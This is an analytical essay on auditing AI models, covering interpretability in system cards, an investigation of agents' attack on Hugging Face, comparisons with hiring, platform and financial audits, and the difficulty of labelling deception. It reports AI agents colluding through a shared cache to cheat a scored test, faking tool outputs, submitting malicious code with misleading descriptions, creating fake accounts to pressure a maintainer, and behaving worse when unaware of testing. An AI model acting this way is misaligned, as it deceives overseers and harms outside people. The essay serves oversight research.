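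People accept some evidence that they cannot check themselves. Jurors, for example, rely on DNA matches without being able to read the laboratory data, partly because scientists have measured how often the method is wrong and because courts have long experience with it. Interpretability tools have neither advantage yet. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether good error rates would be enough to persuade people, and the essay expresses doubt that they would be.

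The Mythos 5 incident partly supports both sides. Behaviour alone did not show what had gone wrong, because the same actions could have come from an honest mistake about the simulation. Anthropic also found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because they concluded from it that nothing was real. Internal evidence ought to help in such cases. Yet Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about interpretability results, which depend on technical details and leave more room for interpretation.

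The legibility argument applies to accusations but is little help when an audit finds nothing wrong, because an auditor cannot point to an act that shows a model has no hidden goal.

### Internals in system cards

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card that describes the tests it ran. In these assessments, the company has used the model's internals to study two things that a transcript may not show: whether the model suspects it is being tested without saying so, and whether it knows it is breaking the rules.

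Models that suspected they were being tested had become a serious problem by 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests. This made it harder for researchers to tell whether the model was aligned or was behaving well only because it thought someone was watching.

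In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview that included a wide-ranging alignment assessment. *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from the behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic also trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability* lists some of the feature labels, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and explains that the researchers used a further calculation to identify which features influenced the model's output.

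Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains how the researchers then tested whether the awareness mattered. They looked in the activations for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so, suppressed those signs and checked whether its behaviour changed. This gives causal evidence about behaviour rather than just a label. One of Anthropic's 2026 system cards includes a review of the alignment section written by a Mythos model. The review listed a finding that suppressing awareness of tests increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. If a model behaves worse when it no longer suspects a test, its ordinary test results probably make it look safer than it is. Evidence from internals can therefore change how much an auditor trusts the behavioural tests, even if it reveals no hidden goal.

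The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 came close to describing the fault that later caused alarm. Anthropic wrote that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping as it acted. Yet Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in alignment tests roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and later said its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the problem was. The internal evidence pointed to the right kind of fault, but an auditor also needs to know how far the model will go and in what circumstances.

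Developers can also use internals as part of a broader safety argument. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. One of the report's claims was that the company's assessment, which included interpretability investigations, had found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals. The argument that such goals are absent depends on a separate claim, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from the assessment. This second claim is in effect about the assessment's miss rate.

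In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems that January. Anthropic found no sign in the incidents of any aim beyond the assigned task, so they do not disprove the claim about goals. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the absence of hidden goals that the model was safe to leave unsupervised.

In these examples, Anthropic's own staff and models analysed the models' internals, and METR reviewed an argument that drew on that analysis. The analysis changed how Anthropic understood its models, but a well-documented change in its overall risk estimate came from the models' behaviour. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

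### The review of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI allowed outside researchers to investigate its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had first agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

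The researchers established that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had used a shared software cache as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how their hacking test was scored so that they could cheat. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as intended. Redwood Research's version of the report cites the test creators' estimate of 30% to 40%.

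The evidence was all text: the messages, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. About 95% of the agents ran on one model, which OpenAI describes as a highly capable research model for internal use only. The outside researchers could not query this model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

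This ruled out some of the most useful checks. The team could not rerun the main model on an edited transcript, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or examine the main model's activations. They could report the reasons the agents gave for joining the attack, but could not test on the model itself whether those reasons had caused it to act.

Other questions were outside the agreed scope. The researchers did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI set the review period, which ended on 13 July, but the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

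The team also depended on OpenAI for its data. For the first visits, the company selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion. It later supplied a broader set, and the researchers estimated that they then had just over 90% of the relevant message board activity. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes the team found were small tests that were easy to spot, but it might have missed more skilful ones.

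The three researchers had too much material to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes one of the most serious attempts to deceive people that the team found, in which an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description. According to METR, the AI that summarised this episode did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. The researchers could not rule out that the AI had lied to them elsewhere. As in Yoo's experiment, a report writer with the right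 evidence could still have misrepresented it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions and considers the review a strong precedent.

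Goyal and colleagues point out that this was the only external investigation of the breach, and that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting. California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

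METR has called for deeper investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the Claude incidents allows more time, initially eight weeks with an option to extend. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits staff to share confidential information. As of 5 November 2026, METR's *Updates* listed no report on that investigation.

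## Standard test batteries and checklist compliance

Auditors can meet every written requirement without answering the question their readers care about. Checklist compliance means that auditors run the required tests and file the results, but nobody pursues the questions the tests leave unanswered. METR avoided this in its review of the Hugging Face breach by stating which questions it had not investigated and calling for further work.

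Even an honest and careful auditor can fall into checklist compliance. On the *AuditBench* models, someone could run every white-box tool on the standard 50 prompts and report the results accurately without finding the bias towards Anthropic's staff. The failure would be not asking afterwards which kinds of user the prompts had left out.

### How a required test becomes a formality

Developers who know what the test is can aim for a good score. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring audits in New York, notes that measurements tend to become less reliable the more people base decisions on them, especially near a pass mark. An AI developer could weaken a test this way without meaning to. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, all with the same hidden goal, and screens them with a suite that detects 75% of such models. If the suite's errors are independent, the chance that at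 least one version passes is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The company could then release a version that passed and truthfully report a clean result.

A clean report also tends to end the enquiry, because anyone who wants to keep looking has to justify the cost and delay without evidence of a problem.

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, and it has reasons to prefer a narrow audit, which is cheaper, faster and less likely to turn up something unexpected. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm particular evaluations or claims, "where appropriate". Confirming claims is a legitimate service, but an auditor who does only that will not look for risks the company has overlooked.

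Finally, written standards fall behind the models. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce reported that leading models behave slightly differently depending on who they think the user is, and are more cautious with employees of AI labs. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A standard written for the older models might tell auditors to search the reasoning for such signs, and a newer model would pass that check whether or not it had recognised the auditor.

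### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest existing parallel to a mandatory push-button suite. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for bias by sex and race, and employers must publish a summary of the results. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law does not require any particular ratio.

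For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Bad results may have stayed private, since several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer.

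Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain many ratios, so this finding contrasts less with the earlier study than it seems to. Still, it shows that a standard test can produce unwelcome results and that some employers publish them.

The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

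s/(n + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose 50 more people applied in the example above without giving their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 40/150 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. On the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

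Some audits barely tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when they do not have enough real records, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. One report based entirely on test data had a dashboard with every result in green. Another auditor declared that tools "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

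An auditor with perfect data could still miss a serious bias. For tools that give applicants a score, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have all of the top 20 scores. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 applicants will interview no women.

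Automating the calculation does not remove these problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software they built to run the required tests. They still list data reliability, the choice of metrics and the demographic groups covered among the issues lawmakers need to address.

Official review also caught few of the faults. The city's enforcement agency checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also found that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency might have found more problems if it had followed the workbook.

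New York's experience is good evidence that an auditor can complete a required test and learn little about the system. It is weaker evidence about how many AI developers would avoid an audit, because a law could identify the few largest developers by their spending or computing power. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the city's law is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, so a broader law might achieve more. However, an advanced AI model might change its behaviour when it recognises a test, which hiring software does not do.

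### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. These audits resemble a future AI audit more closely than New York's do. The auditors examine complex algorithms, and many work under ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard. But the DSA sets duties for the platforms without prescribing tests, so auditors have wide discretion over how to check compliance.

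Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four reports from the first round of audits, in 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The table shows how the auditors approached three of the duties.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
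| Show no profiled advertising to known minors | Stated that age classification was reasonably accurate, without figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Did not examine age detection, citing an official investigation |
| Allow no advertising based on sensitive personal data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

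TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that the evidence was limited, while the other platforms received positive ones even where their reports gave no supporting figures. Four reports are too few to establish a general pattern, and Solarova and colleagues could not see the confidential versions. But if auditors expect to issue a worse opinion whenever they admit a limitation, they have a reason not to look for limitations.

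An audit can also confirm that a feature exists without testing whether it works. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, the explanation was "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that each video came with an explanation would not have noticed that these were false.

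Contracts limited the scope of some audits. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's agreement with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. EY therefore judged Facebook partly by Meta's own definitions of terms such as "promptly". It also gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the European Commission was already investigating them. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms.

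Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed industry guidance and withheld its conclusions on matters under investigation. X has not said that it changed auditors to get a gentler report, but the system allowed it to replace a critical auditor with one that was predictably reluctant to give an opinion.

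According to KPMG, 18 of the first 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified overall report. But KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that opinions on individual duties improved, with the share of positive ones rising from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second and the share of negative ones falling from 11% to 6%. X had no negative opinion on any single duty in the second year, although its overall opinion was still negative because of the many investigations. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself, so it is not a neutral observer. The rise in positive opinions could mean that platforms complied better or that auditors asked less of them.

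The DSA audits show that checklist compliance can arise without a fixed checklist, because auditors can choose procedures that are easy to complete when a law is vague. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, also found significant problems in how the first 19 audits verified the platforms' transparency practices. But the DSA doesn't require a standard battery of tests, so its audits cannot show whether one would have improved them.

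### Inspections of financial audits

Financial auditing has had detailed standards for decades, and inspectors check the auditors' work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviews a selection of each firm's audits and puts its most serious findings about individual audits in Part I.A of its reports. According to the PCAOB's *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data*, such a finding means the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence when it issued its opinion.

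Such findings are common. The PCAOB reported deficiencies of this kind in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Two smaller firms, BDO USA and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025.

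Auditors may really have improved. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which presents the industry's view, says firms are making meaningful progress on earlier findings. But Ellis (2026) notes that over the past year the PCAOB, which inspects the firms, had its leadership replaced and its budget cut while under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. The fall in the deficiency rate also accelerated in 2025, when one might have expected it to slow as the rate approached zero, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that EY's deficient audits went from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in a single year.

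Results elsewhere do not show the same improvement. In an international survey of regulators, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The survey covers firms in the six largest global networks, which include the Big Four. Regulators may define findings differently, so these rates are hard to compare with the American ones.

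These rates measure how often auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions, not how often they missed errors in the accounts. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. The comparison with AI therefore supports only the limited conclusion that auditors with mature standards, long experience and regular inspections still often sign opinions without enough evidence. AI auditors have none of these advantages, so there is little reason to expect them to do better at first.

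### The case for a standard battery

Much of this evidence supports more standardisation. EY and KPMG tested the same legal duties in such different ways that readers cannot use the reports to tell which platform complied best. With a required battery, auditors would put the same questions to every AI model and score the answers the same way. It would also prevent them from trying several tests and reporting only the most flattering one, a practice that Gerchick and colleagues compare to scientists searching their data for a significant result.

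Comparisons depend on precise instructions. Even New York's simple formula, which compares each group with the most selected group, caused confusion. It should never produce a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard machine-readable format, a version number for every tool and a central public archive. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a result changed in the second year because the tool had changed.

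A fixed battery is also easy to repeat after every update, whereas a second open investigation might differ from the first because the investigators had new ideas. Repeating the tests takes little work once the software is built, although probes usually need retraining for each new model. Fixed tests are also much easier to validate, since an error rate measured last year is weak evidence about a procedure that has since changed.

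If the law requires a test battery, developers cannot negotiate to leave it out. Meta and EY could agree to exclude legal interpretation from the Facebook audit, but a developer and its auditor could not do the same with a deception test if a regulator had specified the test and the number of questions.

Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team. Few organisations could assemble such a team. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. A well-designed battery would let less specialised auditors run tests that experts had developed. Experts also don't always do better than an automated suite. In phase one of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, a suite that only reported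 its probe scores would probably have beaten the human team.

These are strong reasons to require a battery, but not to make it the only requirement. New York prescribed a statistic while the EU let auditors choose their methods, and audits in both places left obvious questions unanswered. In both systems, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and officials at first did little about gaps in the reports.

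### Designs that keep both

Brundage and colleagues want a standardised process in which auditors can still choose methods and set their own criteria. In practice, a regulator could require the battery and then an open investigation, in which auditors follow up the battery's results and look for problems it does not cover.

It is hard to make sure that the second part happens. EU rules already require DSA auditors to run tests, including tests of algorithms, when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues that research, journalism and whistleblowers had given the auditors ample reason for doubt, but they did little such testing. An auditor whose client prefers a narrow scope may be slow to develop doubts. A regulator could instead require auditors to spend a minimum number of hours on open investigation, whatever the battery shows, and to report how they spent them.

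Investigators could also work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who share an office and social life with the staff may find it hard to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the client.

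Tests can be harder to game if developers do not know them in advance. A regulator could publish the method but withhold the questions, the trained probes and the thresholds. This protection weakens if the developer can record what the auditor asks. Suppose each audit uses a random 200 questions from a bank of 1,000. After five audits, the developer would on average have seen 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the bank. The regulator would have to keep writing new questions, which makes scores less comparable from year to year. A battery with a fixed public core and a changing withheld set could preserve the comparison. Withholding questions also does not stop the model from recognising that it is being tested.

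Regulators could examine the auditors too, by giving them models with planted flaws. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for AI auditors and an oversight body that could revoke it. An exam on planted flaws would fit this scheme, but it would need to include sound models and enough cases to make passing by luck unlikely. If half the models are flawed and the pass mark is 80%, an auditor who guesses has a 19% chance of passing with five models, but only a 0.6% chance with 20. Each exam would also need new models, because auditors could learn to recognise published ones.

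An exam measures whether auditors can find a flaw when they know somebody is checking, but not how hard they look when a client is paying. Inspections of completed audits measure that better, as the New York Comptroller showed by re-examining the 32 audits the city had reviewed. But the changes at the PCAOB show that inspectors also need money and independence.

The simplest reform is to require auditors to state the miss rate of every test. A reader who saw "no hidden goal found; this test misses about half of known cases" would be less likely to treat the matter as closed. Auditors would also have to describe the models used to measure the rate, and write "unknown" where nobody had measured it. The rule should apply to all auditors, because if it were voluntary, candid auditors could look worse than their competitors, much as TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions when it admitted the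 limits of its evidence.

### Grading interpretability claims against guidelines

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) proposes standardising how people judge the research behind the tests. It starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because they had used different methods. Someone deciding whether to rely on either explanation could not have settled the matter from the original papers.

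Under the proposal, researchers would use a public platform to post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that do not fit in a paper. They would draw on these to develop guidelines that auditors could use to check a claim. A separate system would record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each conclusion depends on, so that an auditor could see what else is in doubt when one of them fails.

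The sample guidelines address familiar weaknesses. For a probe, an auditor would check whether the researchers had followed up a correlation by running a causal test. For an SAE feature, the auditor would check its recall (how often it is active when the concept is present). Other guidelines call for testing on random models or scrambled labels, and for reporting cases where the method failed.

Following a guideline to the letter may not be enough. Suppose a checklist asks whether a study used activation patching, the causal check in Yoo's experiment. A study could do this for every part of a proposed mechanism and show that each part affects the answer. That does not show that each part is necessary. Lan and colleagues express the further requirement as

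F(M, C without k) > F(M, C) for every part k of C

M is the whole model, C is the proposed mechanism, and F measures how much their behaviour differs. Removing any part of the mechanism should increase that difference. An auditor who checked only whether a study used patching would not notice if it had never tested this.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and say that guidelines should be "Guides, not Doctrines". They want only minimal requirements, and say nobody should adopt or trust the system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Revising the guidelines continuously would also help them keep up with new methods, though a report would then have to state which version it used.

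These safeguards could weaken once companies or regulators attach consequences to a pass. A developer might choose experiments that meet the guidelines easily, and a buyer might ask only whether the suite had passed. Open criticism should make this harder than under a private audit contract, because outsiders could challenge a weak experiment. But their criticisms would help only if someone read them before relying on the suite.

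The guidelines also mostly concern whether a positive claim is justified, such as the claim that a feature represents deception. A lie probe could pass every causal and statistical check and still miss half of all lies. The guideline on recall comes closest to addressing this problem. An auditor could extend it from single features to the whole suite by requiring results on models known to be bad.

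## Whether the error rates could ever be known

A rule that auditors must publish a suite's miss rate works only if someone can measure that rate. Some researchers doubt that anyone can do so for deception and hidden goals. Together, their doubts form an argument that no suite could ever support a claim that a model lacks such properties.

The argument has three premises. First, researchers cannot measure a miss rate without examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they lack such examples. Second, the tools leave part of every model unexplained, so X could be in that part. Third, a capable model might evade the tools.

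### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make the case about labels in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They work at Google DeepMind and want to detect strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They set aside faults such as flattery because developers can measure those through behaviour and train them away, whereas a strategic deceiver might subvert the measurement. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what outcome it was trying to bring about.

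One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. A stick insect's body deceives predators, but the insect has no plan and cannot stop. A poker player who bluffs acts because of what the opponent will believe. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, has given its owner a false belief, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking obviously sceptical. If the dog goes on whining, it is probably acting from habit.

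A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably like the dog. A harder case is a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this concealment or just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

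A test set that mixes strategic deception with reflexes can make a miss rate almost meaningless. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, of which 60 are strategic and 40 are reflexes, and a detector flags 60 of the 100. They would report a miss rate of 40%. But the miss rate for strategic deception would be 5% if the detector flagged 57 strategic cases and three reflexes, and 67% if it flagged 20 strategic cases and all 40 reflexes.

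Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that writes a lying character's lines may not be trying to deceive the user. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, and between the lines of dialogue it described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze. The benchmark's rules would count this as dishonest, though the model may only have been acting a part. When Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, three of them found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. Asked who had probably written them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. This is only suggestive, because the question may have led the model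 to recognize the scene as artificial. It is also unclear whether a model is deceiving or role-playing in the insider-trading scenario on which Apollo tested its probe.

A model can also treat a prompt meant to tempt it into lying as an instruction. Prompts in an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset stated that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to obstruct the plan. Because it admitted this, it probably did not mean to deceive the user.

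Finally, a prompt may change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and count a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to talk it out of this. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. The first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was honest. Further questioning may not show whether it was, because a lying model could also give consistent answers.

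People face a milder version of these problems with animals. They can often work out what a dog believes from what it does, because they know it wants food. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain, and in a plain conversation the model's only actions are its words.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems and think that each helps but none is enough.

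Researchers could look for statements a model knows are false instead of deceptive intent. Lies are easier to produce than strategic deception, and an auditor could question a model after each test and check its answers for lies. Liars' Bench takes this approach, as do the experiments by Cooney and colleagues and by Hollinsworth and colleagues. But identifying a lie still requires knowing what the model believes. A model may state a falsehood by reflex, or come to believe it because of the prompt. Role-play is even harder to classify, since it is unclear whether a fictional character's true statement should count as honest.

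A model's chain of thought can supply labels for deception. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute the label, and Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. But deception that the model doesn't put into words is then labeled as honest, so researchers cannot tell whether a detector responds to deception in general or only to deception the model has written out. A more capable model may need to write out less of its reasoning to deceive.

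Smith and colleagues initially found model organisms the most promising workaround. However, training a model on examples of lying may teach it only a reflex. Training it on documents about invented facts can instil a belief, but this sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, so researchers still have to check whether the model holds it. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they remove the easiest evidence of it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than the model's assertions. Cooney and colleagues later did this, using French grammar to check for a hidden belief about the user's gender. This approach works well for some of these models, but it requires a belief with consequences that researchers can observe.

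Another option is to study deception that nobody planted. A software agent acts as well as talks, so researchers may catch it doing something that contradicts what it says. But an uncontrolled episode usually has more possible explanations than an experimental result. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

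The last workaround is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also detect strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that, without the missing examples of strategic lies, nobody can confirm that this has worked, though they don't claim that it will fail. Later results are mixed. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained on instructed lies did much worse on other types of lie, while the FIBS probes detected political falsehoods that no researcher had planted.

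Despite these criticisms, Smith and colleagues think that strategic deception is identifiable in principle, as it is in intelligent animals, and that better test cases are possible.

### Natural examples from 2026

More serious natural examples have since occurred. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to AISI (2026), in the most severe case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

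The fake accounts make this look more like the poker player's bluff than the dog's whine, because they had no obvious use except to influence the maintainer. But the role-play problem remains. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replicas of the exercise, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident. If it believed this, it may not have been trying to deceive any real person.

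Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's justifications for this conclusion were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This counts against the role-play explanation, but a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it believes in the middle of a task. Anthropic's experiment on the separate PyPI incident has the same limitation, because the fresh copies that recognised most of the signs of a real system were not trying to complete the exercise.

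The labels for Anthropic's own incidents also changed within six weeks. The company at first blamed mainly operational failures, but by 31 August *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) had added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. A detector that flagged the model's statements as insincere would have seemed wrong in July and partly right in September, when evidence from Anthropic's interpretability tools cast some doubt on those statements.

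Natural examples this serious are also rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the search found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. Even if all four were clear cases of deception, they would be far too few to establish a low miss rate. Researchers can rerun an incident many times in a replica, but all the runs would be versions of one case.

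Collections of natural examples are also biased, because researchers can study only the failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic's original scan of about 141,000 transcripts did not include the set that contained the fourth incident. Well-hidden deception would be even less likely to enter such a collection, so a miss rate measured on it would probably be too low.

The 2026 incidents are more useful for measuring how well a detector predicts harmful actions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Researchers who followed this advice could label a run by whether the model attacked an outside system, without deciding what it believed. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar results in other companies' models, so the cases need not all come from one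 model. A miss rate for reckless actions therefore looks achievable, but it would not cover deception or hidden goals.

### The unexplained part of a model

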